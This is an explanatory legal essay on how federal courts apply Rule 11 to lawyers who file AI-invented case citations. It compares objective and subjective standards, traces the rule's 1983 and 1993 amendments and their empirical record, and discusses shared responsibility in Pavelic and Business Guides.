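# Reasonable inquiry or bad faith: how to judge people who delegate work to AI

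## What the two standards ask of a person who relied on AI

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what lawyers vouch for when they file a brief, complaint or motion in a United States federal court. Since 2023 judges have had to apply it to a new kind of mistake, in which a lawyer gives legal research to an AI system and then cites a court decision the system invented. Judges have used two tests to decide whether that lawyer deserves a penalty. Under objective reasonableness, the judge considers whether the lawyer did what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, regardless of what the lawyer believed. Under subjective bad faith, the judge considers whether the lawyer knew the statement was false, intended to mislead, or deliberately avoided finding out.

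In January 2026 the New Orleans City Attorney's office asked a federal court to dismiss a lawsuit against the city and its police. Jalen Harris, a young lawyer there, had written most of the brief. He began his research on Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions, then turned to ChatGPT. He did not check the citations it produced or try to read the cases, nine of which did not exist. Judge Carl Barbier (2026), in *Daniel Gentry v. Calvin Thompson et al*, found Harris contrite and forthright, and made no finding that he had known or suspected anything was wrong. Barbier still fined him $250, writing that Harris had "undoubtedly violated" the rule under the objective standard that federal courts in Louisiana apply.

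In Manhattan, Harris would probably have paid nothing, because Barbier had raised the matter himself, without a motion from the other side, and federal judges in New York must find subjective bad faith before they impose a sanction that way. A lawyer who sincerely believes an invented case is real has not lied. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), which Rodriguez (2026) cites as an example in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, the New York judge found no bad faith behind the invented citations and imposed no sanction. Gunder (2024), in *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI*, traces through the cases an old legal phrase for such a person, "an empty head but a pure heart". That person is penalised under the objective test but not under the subjective one.

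An objective test still depends partly on who the person is. James Roquemore, Harris's supervisor, had practised for about thirty years and had revised other parts of the brief before it was filed. The invented cases were in bullet points, an odd format that Barbier thought should have made him ask questions. Roquemore's fine was $1,000, four times that of the man who had used ChatGPT.

### A ladder of fault

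Lawyers grade fault by how much the person knew. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would, even without being aware of any danger. Recklessness requires some awareness of risk. In *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, quoting his appeals court, defined it as "deliberate action in the face of a known risk" that the person inexcusably underestimates or ignores. Conscious avoidance is narrower and means being aware of a high probability that a particular thing is false and choosing not to confirm it. Courts can treat that as knowledge. Intent, the highest grade, means knowing that a cited case is fake and filing the brief anyway.

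| Degree of fault | What the lawyer did with the invented case | Objective reasonableness | Subjective bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Checked with proper care and still missed the fake | Passes | Passes |
| Negligence | Believed the case was real and never looked it up | Fails | Passes |
| Recklessness | Knew that AI tools invent cases and filed without looking | Fails | Passes, unless the lawyer also suspected this case |
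| Conscious avoidance | Strongly suspected this case and chose not to look | Fails | Fails |
| Intent | Knew this case was fake | Fails | Fails |

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the well-known 2023 New York decision on invented citations, Judge Castel distinguished careless research from subjective bad faith. "Poor and sloppy research would merely have been objectively unreasonable," he wrote of Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT. He found bad faith because Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, failed to find it, and kept that from the court.

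The table makes the categories look firmer than they are, because judges have classified much the same omission differently. Barbier treated Harris's unchecked citations as a failure of reasonable inquiry. Mehta called it reckless when a lawyer filed authorities from an AI research tool without checking them. Castel found subjective bad faith when Peter LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief without reading any of the cases in it. He reasoned that an inadequate inquiry may be merely unreasonable, but that signing after no inquiry at all was bad faith. LoDuca also knew that Schwartz was working outside his field, and he lied to the court about a vacation, so the ruling does not turn every unchecked brief into bad faith. But it does mean that Harris might not have escaped in Manhattan. In early 2023, a lawyer could plausibly say that he had never heard of an AI system inventing a case. By March 2026,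 Barbier was calling lawyers' misuse of AI "endemic and nationwide", and it is hard to overlook such a widely known risk in good faith.

A third standard, strict liability, punishes the error however careful the person was. Even the lawyer in the top row of the table would be liable. Some judges use language close to this. Rodriguez quotes a California court, in *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton* (2024), as holding that a lawyer's responsibility "is not diminished in the least when the machine goes rogue". But the same court went on to explain that lawyers must check their facts and law, which is a duty of care. For wholly invented cases, the choice between strict liability and negligence makes little practical difference, because anyone can look up a citation in a database, so a careful lawyer will almost always catch the fake. The choice would matter more for subtler errors, such as an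 AI summary that slightly misdescribes a real decision, which even a diligent reader could miss.

### Rule 11 as it stands

Under Rule 11(a), at least one attorney of record must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, and a party without a lawyer must sign personally. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly adds the missing signature.

Rule 11(b) attaches a certification to the act of presenting a paper to the court, "whether by signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it". The person who presents it certifies four things:

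1. The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment, needless delay or running up the other side's costs.
2. Its legal contentions have a warrant in existing law, or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law or establishing new law.
3. Its factual contentions have evidentiary support, or, if the paper identifies them as such, will probably have it after further investigation.
4. Its denials of the other side's facts have a warrant in the evidence, or, if so identified, rest reasonably on belief or a lack of information.

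The person certifies all of this to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Most of the argument about AI is about those words. The belief has to follow an inquiry, and the judge decides whether that inquiry was reasonable. If the rule required only belief, the test would be subjective and Harris would have passed it. This wording does not impose strict liability under Rule 11, because the person does not certify that the paper is correct. Gunder adds that courts resolve doubts in favour of the accused lawyer.

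For case law, the minimum inquiry is light. Barbier read the rule as implicitly requiring lawyers to read the cases they cite. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held much the same in a 2024 decision that Rodriguez quotes, saying that lawyers must read their authorities and "thereby confirm the existence and validity" of them. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), which Rodriguez also describes, a lawyer said in his defense that he had used Lexis+ AI, a product from an established legal publisher. The court answered that good-faith use of a reputable tool was no excuse and fined him $3,500.

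The words "later advocating" extend the duty past the day of filing. Castel held that failing to correct a statement in a pending motion counts as advocating it. A lawyer who leaves a brief unchanged after learning from an opponent that a cited case does not exist therefore certifies the citation a second time.

Rule 11(c) offers two routes to sanctions. Under 11(c)(2), the opposing party serves a separate motion describing the violation and then waits 21 days. If the other side withdraws or corrects the paper within this period, known as the safe harbor, the motion never reaches the judge. Under 11(c)(3), the judge acts without a motion from the opposing party, by ordering the lawyer to show cause why specific conduct has not violated the rule, and there is no safe harbor. On either route, the court must give notice and a chance to respond before it sanctions anyone. It may then sanction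 any lawyer, firm or party that broke the rule or is responsible for the violation. Absent exceptional circumstances, a firm must be held jointly responsible for violations by its partners, associates and employees, which is the closest Rule 11 comes to liability without fault.

The sanction must go no further than "what suffices to deter repetition" by this lawyer or by others in the same position. It can be a reprimand, a training course or a penalty paid into court. The judge can make the lawyer pay the other side's fees under the rule only on a motion. The judge cannot make a represented client pay for a bad legal argument under 11(b)(2). Without a motion, the judge can impose a monetary sanction only by issuing the order to show cause before the parties settle or voluntarily dismiss the claims. Rule 11 does not cover discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, or a claim that a lawyer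 first makes orally in court.

When a party moves for sanctions under Rule 11(c), courts ask only whether the lawyer behaved reasonably, but when the judge starts the process, courts disagree about whether the lawyer must have acted in bad faith. The text of the rule doesn't set a different state of mind for the two routes. The distinction comes from a 1993 committee note, which described court-initiated cases as ordinarily "akin to a contempt of court", and from the Second Circuit's reading of that note. The disagreement matters a good deal for AI because, as Rodriguez found, judges have started most of the proceedings over invented citations.

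### Why an invented case is not "existing law"

A fabricated citation refers to a case, quotation or holding that does not exist. The brief in *Smith v. Athena* contained examples of each kind. Of the nine cases it cited, one did not exist and came with an invented quotation, four were real but came with invented quotations, and four were real but did not support the point the lawyer cited them for.

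Language models learn patterns from an enormous body of text and, as Gunder explains, compose answers by predicting what comes next, so they can invent citations. A legal citation has a standard form, with two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page, a court and a year, and a model can fill in each part plausibly without looking anything up. In *Mata*, the invented *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* had a volume and page number that belong to a different decision and a docket number that belongs to yet another. Asking the model whether a case is real is a poor check, because the same process produces the reply. Schwartz asked ChatGPT about *Varghese* and got the reply that the case "does indeed exist". Many legal research products now retrieve real decisions before composing an answer, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Gunder cites tests from 2024 in which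 such products still produced false material between 17% and 33% of the time, but those products are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

Rule 11(b)(2) leaves room for weak arguments. Under the Second Circuit decisions that Castel collected, a lawyer is not sanctioned merely for getting the law wrong or for making an argument that is unlikely to succeed. A lawyer may even concede that every precedent is against the client and ask the court to change the law. But Castel held that an invented opinion is not "existing law", and that citing one gives no nonfrivolous ground for extending, modifying or reversing the law. An argument for changing the law has to start from what the law is, and *Varghese* was never part of the law because no court decided it.

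The rule covers legal *contentions*, and a contention can be correct even if the case cited for it is fake. If a lawyer states settled law accurately but cites an invented decision for it, real law still supports the contention, so on a literal reading the certification might hold. Castel did not have to face that problem, because hardly any of the genuine authorities in the *Mata* brief supported the points for which it cited them. But he gave a second ground that would cover it: trying to persuade a court with fake opinions is "an abuse of the adversary system", whatever the merits of the underlying point.

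### Two other powers

Judges who find Rule 11 too narrow or too slow can turn to a statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927. It lets a court make a lawyer personally pay the excess costs and fees caused when the lawyer "multiplies the proceedings in any case unreasonably and vexatiously". Some courts require proof that the lawyer acted in bad faith, while others accept recklessness, as Kevin Kifer notes in an article on the statute. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepts recklessness. The Ninth Circuit, on the west coast, requires subjective bad faith, according to *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Ramey, 2026), which asks the Supreme Court to review a dispute between EscapeX and Google. The petition presents one side's account of the law.

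Section 1927 also requires that the lawyer prolonged the case, and on this point too judges have reached different conclusions about similar conduct. Castel declined to apply the statute in *Mata* because, he wrote, the fake cases had caused several kinds of harm but not delay. Mehta applied it in *Smith v. Athena* because the other side had to spend part of its reply brief addressing the false citations, and he ordered the lawyer to pay for that brief and the motion it supported.

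The other source is inherent power, a court's authority to punish abuse of its process without relying on a written rule. The leading case is *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), about a man who tried to escape a contract to sell a television station. His tactics included fraud, false pleadings and delay, and much of this conduct fell outside Rule 11 because it didn't involve papers filed in court. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order that he pay all of his opponent's legal fees, $996,644.65. It said inherent power is broader than the written rules because it covers clients as well as lawyers, and every kind of litigation abuse, but narrower because a court that uses it to shift fees must generally find bad faith or wilful disobedience of an order. Rule 11, the Court noted, sets an objective standard of reasonable inquiry. It was describing the rule as it stood before the 1993 amendment, which gave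 rise to the present disagreement.

A court that finds bad faith can therefore impose sanctions under Rule 11, § 1927 and its inherent power at once. The National Law Review reports a case in which a lawyer kept filing unchecked, AI-generated papers with false citations after court orders and threats of sanctions. Judge Failla found bad faith and relied on all three sources. She awarded the other side its fees, struck the client's submissions and entered a default judgment against the client.

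## The 1983 rule: a duty of reasonable inquiry with compulsory sanctions

Jalen Harris, the New Orleans lawyer who never looked up his nine invented cases, would probably have escaped punishment under Rule 11 before it was amended on 1 August 1983. Until then, federal judges mainly asked whether a lawyer honestly believed in what he had signed. The amendment replaced that subjective test with an objective one in every federal trial court, so it is the closest thing the courts have to an experiment on the two standards. The effects of the new test are hard to isolate, though, because the same amendment also required judges to punish every violation they found and invited them to make the offender pay the other side's legal fees.

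### "Good ground" and good faith, 1938 to 1983

Under the original 1938 rule, a lawyer who signed a pleading certified that he had read it, that to the best of his knowledge, information and belief there was "good ground to support it", and that its purpose was not delay. Carter (1985), in *The History and Purposes of Rule 11*, traced "good ground" to an 1838 treatise by Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice, who did not define it. Carter, a federal judge in Manhattan, thought the phrase had remained vague ever since. The rule's text did not make clear whether lawyers were vouching for the law as well as the facts, although judges who faced the question tended to say they were.

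Read literally, the rule let a lawyer sign without looking into anything outside the pleading, but judges still inferred some duty to investigate. In *Freeman v. Kirby* (1961), a lawyer had sued for fraud in the names of people he had never met. He later cited some memoranda as his grounds, but he had not found out who wrote them or whether they were true. Lawyers at another firm had written them, and regarded the evidence as rumour and hearsay. The judge found a violation even though the lawyer had not known that the claim was false. But courts eventually required only subjective good faith, which, as Carter put it, they tended to find "rather easily". They found it, for example, in a lawyer who had relied entirely on a *Wall Street Journal* article.

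The penalties were awkward too. A judge could strike the pleading as "sham and false", which made the client suffer for the lawyer's conduct, or impose unspecified discipline for a "wilful violation". Judges seldom did either. *The Seven Year Itch* (Baum, 1991) summarises the case count in *Honesty in Pleading and Its Enforcement* (Risinger, 1976), which found 19 genuine Rule 11 motions since 1938, with violations in 11 of them. Four of the 11 were decided on other grounds. In the remaining seven, judges took no action in two, chose another sanction in three and struck the pleading in two, and an appeals court reversed one of the decisions to strike. A judge who wanted a lawyer to pay the other side's fees generally had to use § 1927 or inherent power, and *Practice and Procedure under Amended Rule 11 of the Federal Rules* (Roddy and Webb, 1986) collects decisions that required bad faith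 for those as well.

### What the amendment changed

| | 1938 rule | 1983 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Duty before signing | Read the pleading | Read the paper and make a reasonable inquiry |
| What the signature certified | "Good ground", and no purpose of delay | A sound basis in fact; a warrant in existing law or in a good-faith argument for changing it; no improper purpose |
| State of mind needed for a penalty | Wilfulness, or intent to defeat the rule | None |
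| The judge's choice | "May" penalise | "Shall" sanction |
| Penalties named | Striking the pleading; unspecified discipline | Any appropriate sanction, including the other side's expenses and lawyers' fees |
| Who could pay | The lawyer faced discipline; the client lost the pleading | The signer, the client, or both |

In a note published with the new text, the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which drafts amendments for the federal courts, said that the old rule had not deterred abuse. It said judges were reluctant to punish anyone because they were unsure when to act, what standard to hold lawyers to and which penalties they could use. The committee hoped that firmer sanctions would discourage delaying tactics and reduce the number of frivolous claims and defenses. It described the new standard as reasonableness under the circumstances. It meant this standard to be stricter than good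 faith, so it expected more violations.

The committee also tried to protect honest lawyers. *Report on the 1993 Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11* (Berman, Hasselbarth and Klidonas, 2010) quotes the committee's warning that judges should avoid "using the wisdom of hindsight" and should ask what was reasonable to believe when the lawyer signed. Judges considered what the lawyer actually knew only when choosing the sanction, so an honest lawyer who had done too little research might receive a lighter penalty but would still be found in violation.

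Nobody had measured the problem the amendment was supposed to solve. Judge William Schwarzer (1985), who defended the change in *Sanctions Under the New Federal Rule 11*, wrote that there was "at least anecdotal evidence" of widespread abuse. Kritzer and Zemans (1993), in *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation*, wrote that no one had bothered to find out whether frivolous cases existed in significant numbers. Later researchers therefore had no count of baseless filings from before 1983 to compare with later years.

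### More cases, badly counted

Reported decisions multiplied after the 1983 amendment. According to Baum, by 1990 the Advisory Committee was contrasting 11 decisions under the old rule with more than 1,000 under the new one. That comparison exaggerates the change, because the 11 are the violations Risinger counted, while the 1,000 are decisions applying the rule, whatever the result. In Kritzer and Zemans's fairer comparison, judges imposed Rule 11 sanctions in 3 reported cases between 1938 and 1976, and trial judges imposed them in 379 between 1983 and 1989. Berman and colleagues repeat a larger contrast, between about 25 reported cases in the 45 years before the amendment and at least 6,000 in the ten years after it, but the second figure comes from computer databases, which include many opinions missing from the printed reports.

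Published opinions are a poor guide in any case. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, studied Rule 11 for the Advisory Committee. Its summary of that research, *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991), found that just two of the country's districts had produced 38% of the published opinions. In the five districts that the Center examined closely, judges published 66 opinions on Rule 11 between 1983 and 1989, while the court files for a shorter period contained 769 rulings.

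Three large studies looked beyond the published opinions. One came from a task force of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Philadelphia. According to Hess (1992), in *Rule 11 Practice in Federal and State Court*, the task force analysed every Rule 11 question that trial judges in the circuit decided between July 1987 and June 1988, and surveyed the circuit's judges and lawyers. Its first recommendation was more research.

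The Federal Judicial Center searched the dockets of 55,328 recent cases in Arizona, Washington, D.C., northern Georgia, eastern Michigan and western Texas, and read the files of the 980 in which someone had raised Rule 11. It also sent a questionnaire to all 751 federal trial judges, and 78% replied. In the spring of 1991, the American Judicature Society sent a 12-page questionnaire to 4,496 lawyers in 11 districts, with a covering letter from the chief judge of the circuit, and almost 75% answered. *Some Realism About Empiricism* (Tobias, 1994) called the Society's study the most comprehensive empirical study of the rule, but criticised some of its claims.

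Rule 11 sanctions came up less often than the debate about the rule suggested. The Center estimated that someone sought or proposed sanctions in 2.0% to 3.1% of cases, depending on the district. When judges ruled on sanctions, they imposed them 20% to 31% of the time.

### Whether lawyers checked more

The amendment was meant to make lawyers "stop and think" before they filed, but whether they did so is much harder to observe than a fine. *Federal Rule 11* (1987), an article for practitioners, reported an impression that lawyers were "apparently more careful" in investigating the facts and the law. The Federal Judicial Center asked judges whether groundless litigation had changed in their districts since 1983. About 41% thought the problem had eased, 43% saw no change and 8% thought it had got worse. More judges would probably have noticed if the new duty had transformed lawyers' habits,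 but judges see only the finished filing and have to guess at the research behind it.

The judges saw more effect on plaintiffs than on defendants. A little over half rated the rule moderately or very effective at deterring groundless factual claims in complaints, while fewer than 30% said the same of groundless denials in answers. Complaints were also the target of 34% to 54% of the Rule 11 motions and orders in the five districts, compared with 4% or 5% for answers. So the deterrence seems to have been strongest where lawyers used the rule most. Even so, only 23% of the judges called Rule 11 sanctions very effective against groundless litigation, while about 51% said so of a prompt ruling on a motion to dismiss.

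The American Judicature Society's survey measured lawyers' own behaviour more directly. One question covered cases from the previous 12 months in which the other side never mentioned Rule 11 but the lawyer considered it in deciding what to do. Extra checking should show up in the answers to this question, since most research happens without an opponent or a judge knowing about it. Kritzer and Zemans found that lawyers in some districts were about twice as likely as lawyers in others to report such a case. They could explain most of the variation in Rule 11 activity by structural and situational differences, such as city size, without assuming that each legal community had its own customs.

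These answers show that the rule affected some lawyers who never faced a motion. They are weaker evidence that it improved research, because a lawyer who did more research and a lawyer who dropped a sound but unusual argument could both truthfully say that Rule 11 had influenced them.

### Litigation about litigation

Critics soon complained of "satellite litigation", meaning disputes over sanctions that grow into litigation of their own. In *Gaiardo v. Ethyl*, an employer defeated a lawsuit by one of its workers and then, more than two months after the judgment, demanded $11,000 in fees and expenses under Rule 11. The trial judge refused because the worker had had reasonable grounds to sue, and the appeals court affirmed in an opinion by Judge Weis (1987), so two courts spent time on the demand after the lawsuit itself was over. Lawyers also sought sanctions over sanctions motions. Roddy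 and Webb cite a North Carolina case in which the defense answered a Rule 11 motion with one of its own, and the judge sanctioned the defense lawyers for it.

Such requests often failed in Spokane, Washington. Hess examined 6,841 civil cases filed in the federal court there between August 1983 and the end of 1990 and found 110 formal requests for sanctions, of which the court granted 19. Among requests that challenged a motion, the most common target was another request for sanctions. Sanctions activity fell for a while but rose sharply in 1989 and 1990, although some commentators had expected it to settle down once lawyers knew the rule.

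Judges shared some of the irritation. In the Federal Judicial Center's *Rule 11*, the full report of the 1991 study, 38% of judges said that at least half of all requests for sanctions were themselves groundless. Half thought that a request usually made opposing lawyers more hostile to each other. But the burden on the courts was modest. In the five districts, judges devoted an average of 1.2 to 2.5 pages of their written opinions to Rule 11, and 72% of judges thought the benefits were worth the time.

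The complaint about inconsistency is stronger. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in none of his or her Rule 11 rulings, another in 11% and a third in 57%. The Center did not try to explain this spread, and some of it may reflect differences between the cases. But in the mid-1980s Saul Kassin gave 292 federal judges the same ten hypothetical cases, and Roddy and Webb report that those judges also disagreed about how far the new rule reached. The appeals courts corrected some of the results. Of the 346 appellate opinions on Rule 11 published from 1984 through 1989, 69 reversed an order imposing sanctions. In about 13 of those, the appeals court decided that the claim or defense sanctioned as baseless was right.

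Those 13 or so cases are the best evidence against the objective test, because they show judges treating a correct position as unreasonable. But they are few, and appeals courts are more likely to publish a reversal than a routine affirmance. They also concern disputes over what a lawyer could reasonably argue, and a judge is much less likely to be wrong about whether a cited case exists.

### The pull of the fee award

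The 1983 text left the choice of sanction to judges, who mostly ordered offenders to pay their opponents. In the five districts, between 70% and 93% of orders imposing sanctions did so. The median award ranged from $1,000 in eastern Michigan to $3,776 in Washington, D.C., and the largest award was $50,000. Fines payable to the court were rare, and two districts had none. The Federal Judicial Center concluded that Rule 11 had worked mainly to shift costs from one party to another.

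People disagreed about whether that was a perversion of the rule or its purpose. Baum contrasts two leading interpreters of the rule, Arthur Miller, formerly the Advisory Committee's reporter, who saw sanctions as a way to shift costs, and Schwarzer, who saw them as punishment. The Supreme Court settled the matter in *Cooter & Gell v. Hartmarx* (1990), holding that the central purpose of Rule 11 is to deter baseless filings. Compensation was secondary, and the Court refused to add the opponent's costs of the appeal to the award. In that case, a law firm had accused a clothing company of a nationwide conspiracy after telephoning salespeople at menswear shops in four cities, and the Court upheld the finding that this was too little research. It also told appeals courts to overturn a trial judge's Rule 11 decision only for an abuse of discretion, which made it harder to correct the kind of inconsistency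 seen in Arizona.

If the aim is deterrence, it is odd to make the lawyer pay the opponent. A lawyer who did too little research loses the same amount whether the money goes to the court or to the other side, but paying the opponent gives them a reason to seek sanctions in doubtful cases. In the five districts, parties' motions started between 93% and 98% of sanctions disputes, and judges raised only a handful.

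Opponents' motions for sanctions caused trouble in the 1980s, but judges have started most of the proceedings over invented citations. The earlier trouble is therefore weak evidence against an objective test that judges apply on their own initiative.

### Civil rights plaintiffs

The most serious criticism of the 1983 rule was that it deterred lawyers from bringing legitimate claims, which critics called a chilling effect. Civil rights lawyers often ask courts to extend the law, and their clients may need evidence that the defendant holds. Such a lawyer might honestly believe in a claim, investigate it as far as the client's money allowed, and still fear that a judge would later call the inquiry unreasonable, so the cautious choice was sometimes to turn the client away.

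| District | Civil rights cases with Rule 11 activity | Contract cases with Rule 11 activity | Sanction rate, civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers | Sanction rate, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 6.9% | 3.4% | 7% | 28% |
| Washington, D.C. | 3.6% | 3.5% | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 5.6% | 2.6% | 17% | 28% |
| Eastern Michigan | 6.3% | 2.4% | 26% | 32% |
| Western Texas | 6.7% | 3.4% | 23% | 33% |

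In four of the five districts the Federal Judicial Center studied, Rule 11 came up about twice as often in civil rights cases as in contract cases. But when judges ruled, they sanctioned civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers, and those lawyers, less often than everyone else. Many of the sanctions in civil rights cases fell on people without lawyers or on defendants. The critics were therefore right that civil rights cases attracted more motions, but the figures give little support to the claim that judges were harder on civil rights lawyers. Still, a lawyer working for a poor client has to spend time and money opposing even a motion that fails.

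Thomas Willging, one of the researchers, read the file of every civil rights case that had ended in sanctions in the five districts. He looked for reasonable arguments that judges had punished, and concluded that they had not punished any good-faith argument for changing the law. The sanctioned lawyers had tended to ignore the precedents against them or not know those precedents existed.

In *Shine-Lagow v. Shine*, one of the more sympathetic cases, a divorced woman in Texas wanted to move her children to another county. Her former husband, a state legislator, blocked her with a statute that gave legislators almost automatic postponements. When she challenged the statute in federal court, her lawyers named two state judges as defendants, "with great hesitancy, if not regret". They had missed a decision requiring her to exhaust her remedies in the state courts first, and the court awarded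 the two judges $1,500. By the account in the file, her lawyers had acted openly and reluctantly, and under the 1938 rule they would very likely have paid nothing.

Willging's reading is good evidence about the claims that judges punished, but it cannot settle the argument about chilling, because a claim that a lawyer was too frightened to bring leaves no court file. Only 5% of the judges thought the rule had impeded the development of the law, but they never saw the cases that lawyers turned away. The American Judicature Society asked lawyers whether they had declined a case for fear of sanctions, and Kritzer and Zemans found that the proportion who had was about three times as high in some districts as in others. Fear of the rule therefore kept some cases out of court, but a count of refusals does not show how many were the baseless cases that the Advisory Committee had wanted lawyers to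 decline.

### Which part of the amendment did the harm

The objective test, compulsory sanctions and express fee awards all took effect on the same day in every federal court, with a good deal of publicity. Lawyers who had ignored Rule 11 for decades now knew about it, and that alone could have led to both more research and more motions. No federal court had the objective test without compulsory sanctions, so none of the large studies could compare courts that had only the test with courts that had both.

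Hess counted 16 states whose rules still followed the old federal wording in the early 1990s and 34 that had broadly adopted the new one. A comparison of matched states from the two groups would have revealed more about the objective test than any study done in the federal courts. Hess's own study instead compared the federal and state courts in Spokane, where Washington State's rule was almost identical to the federal one.

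Without such a study, we can only separate the effects of the rule's parts by reasoning about how each one works. The objective test led directly to the punishment of honest lawyers for poor research, as in *Shine-Lagow*. It also led to the sanctions that appeals courts reversed because the underlying claim was sound, at least where the lawyer had been sincere. Fee awards contributed more to the flood of motions, since a party with nothing to gain would seldom have paid a lawyer to write one. The objective test also contributed, because it let a party ask for sanctions without proving what the other lawyer had known.

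Compulsory sanctions also gave lawyers little reason to correct their mistakes. Once a lawyer had signed a deficient paper, the violation was complete, and the judge had to punish it even if the lawyer later abandoned the claim. In *Cooter & Gell*, the firm had already dropped its lawsuit, but the Court held that it could still be sanctioned. The Advisory Committee came to accept that the 1983 rule gave parties "little incentive, and perhaps a disincentive" to abandon a position they could no longer support. This is a bad result for anyone who wants people to check their work, because it penalises a lawyer for admitting a mistake. The objective test does not require that result, since a rule can judge lawyers by whether their research was reasonable and still reward those who correct a paper quickly.

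Compulsory sanctions may also have made judges' findings less reliable. The Federal Judicial Center pointed out that a judge who disliked imposing sanctions could avoid them by never finding a violation. Two judges might then agree that the research was poor and still rule differently because one thought the penalty was unfair. This could explain some of the inconsistency that critics blamed on the vagueness of "reasonable".

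At least one judge withdrew a sanction against a lawyer to avoid discouraging other civil rights lawyers. In *Hopkins v. City of Sierra Vista*, an Arizona case about police entering a man's apartment, the court ordered the plaintiff and his lawyer to pay $6,000 because they had not researched the law adequately. On reconsideration, the judge cancelled the lawyer's share and charged the client under a separate fee statute.

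About 80% of the judges wanted to keep the rule as it was, and only 7% wanted the pre-1983 wording back. The remaining eighth wanted some other amendment, most commonly one that would let judges decide whether to impose a sanction at all. These views came from the people who imposed the sanctions, not the people who paid them, but they fit the other evidence that dissatisfaction centred more on the compulsory penalty than on the duty to investigate. In 1993 the rule's drafters kept the objective duty but made sanctions discretionary, restricted fee awards and gave lawyers time to withdraw a paper.

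## Relying on other people's work before AI: Pavelic and Business Guides

Lawyers rarely do all the inquiry behind a court paper themselves. Junior colleagues draft the briefs, clients supply the facts, and lawyers in other cities send finished papers for a local lawyer to sign. In the years before the 1993 amendment, the Supreme Court twice had to decide who was responsible when someone involved made a mistake.

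### A forgery claim and a $100,000 sanction

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) began as a lawsuit over a film script. Northern Calloway said that Marvel and others had developed his script without permission. His lawyer, Ray LeFlore, attached documents to the complaint, and the defendants pointed out that these documents gave them the right to develop the script. The judge dismissed the complaint because it left out the copyright's registration number and the dates of the copying, but let Calloway try again. Several weeks later LeFlore filed a new version alleging that the defendants had forged Calloway's signatures on the documents.

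LeFlore then formed a partnership with Radovan Pavelic and kept signing papers in the case, now in the firm's name. At trial the judge found too little evidence of forgery to send that claim to the jury, and the jury rejected the other claims. The judge imposed a $100,000 sanction on the firm because the forgery claim had no basis in fact and LeFlore had not investigated it properly. Pavelic objected that the firm had not existed for much of the case, and that the rule applied only to the lawyer who signed. The judge accepted the first point and moved half of the sanction to LeFlore personally.

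The Supreme Court voted eight to one to relieve the firm of the other half. Justice Scalia relied mostly on the wording of the 1983 text, which required a signature "in the attorney's individual name" and directed judges to sanction "the person who signed". He read both phrases as meaning the same individual. Marvel invoked ordinary partnership law, under which partners are liable for each other's authorised acts. Scalia replied that Rule 11 departs from that law because its duty is nondelegable. A lawyer who signs cannot "leave it to some trusted subordinate, or to one of his partners" to decide whether the paper is sound, and by signing he tells the court that "he personally has applied his own judgment".

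A lawyer with a nondelegable duty can still share the work. LeFlore could have sent someone else to examine the signatures and interview witnesses. But he had to decide for himself whether the results justified accusing people of forgery, and he would be responsible for that decision no matter who had gathered the evidence.

The appeals court had upheld the sanction on the firm partly because it expected firms at risk of sanctions to monitor their lawyers more closely. Scalia countered that a lawyer has more reason to take care if he knows the whole penalty will fall on him than if his firm might absorb part of it. Justice Marshall, dissenting alone, thought a lawyer might be more careful if a mistake would cost the firm money as well, and that a trial judge who had watched the case could divide the penalty sensibly between the two.

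Neither justice had evidence about which penalty leads to more checking, and Scalia said only that his view was "at least arguable". His view is most persuasive for a lawyer like LeFlore, a partner who had been running the case since before the firm existed and could investigate as thoroughly as he liked. An associate at a large firm can look up every case in a brief, but the firm decides how many briefs are due that week, who reviews them, whether everyone can use a reliable legal database and which AI tools are allowed. Fining only the associate gives the firm little reason to change any of that.

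### How firms came to share the penalty

Marshall had wanted judges to be free to sanction a law firm, and the rule's drafters went further. Stott (1993) reprints their two drafts in *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11*. The 1991 draft allowed judges to sanction a firm that was responsible for a violation. The 1992 draft added a sentence that holds firms jointly responsible in all but exceptional circumstances, and that sentence took effect the following year.

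The new sentence was originally in the paragraph about motions by the opposing party, where the 21-day safe harbor applies. That made some sense, since a firm that leaves a bad paper in place for those 21 days has missed its own chance to check it. The sentence is now in Rule 11(c)(1), before both routes to sanctions, so on its face it also covers proceedings that a judge starts without warning.

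This did not reduce signers' responsibility. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, describes their duty as still nondelegable. Joint responsibility seems the better arrangement because it puts pressure on both the lawyer, who can open the cited case, and the firm, which can make sure the lawyer has time to do so. It can be hard on a tiny firm, where one partner may know little about the other's cases. Pavelic became a partner after LeFlore had made the forgery claim, so he might fairly have argued that his circumstances were exceptional, although the firm's papers kept repeating the claim.

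### The planted errors

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991), the careless party was the client. Business Guides published directories for 18 areas of retail trade. To catch copiers, it planted small errors called seeds in them, such as a transposed digit in a zip code, a misspelled name or a business that did not exist. If a competitor's directory contained the same error, Business Guides treated that as evidence of copying.

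On 31 October 1986 the company sued Chromatic, a one-man business run from a garage in California, and asked for an emergency order against it. The company said it had found ten of its seeds in Chromatic's directory. The company's president and a lawyer from Finley, Kumble, a large national firm, signed the application. Victoria Burdick, a sales representative, identified the ten listings in a sworn statement but did not say what was wrong with each one.

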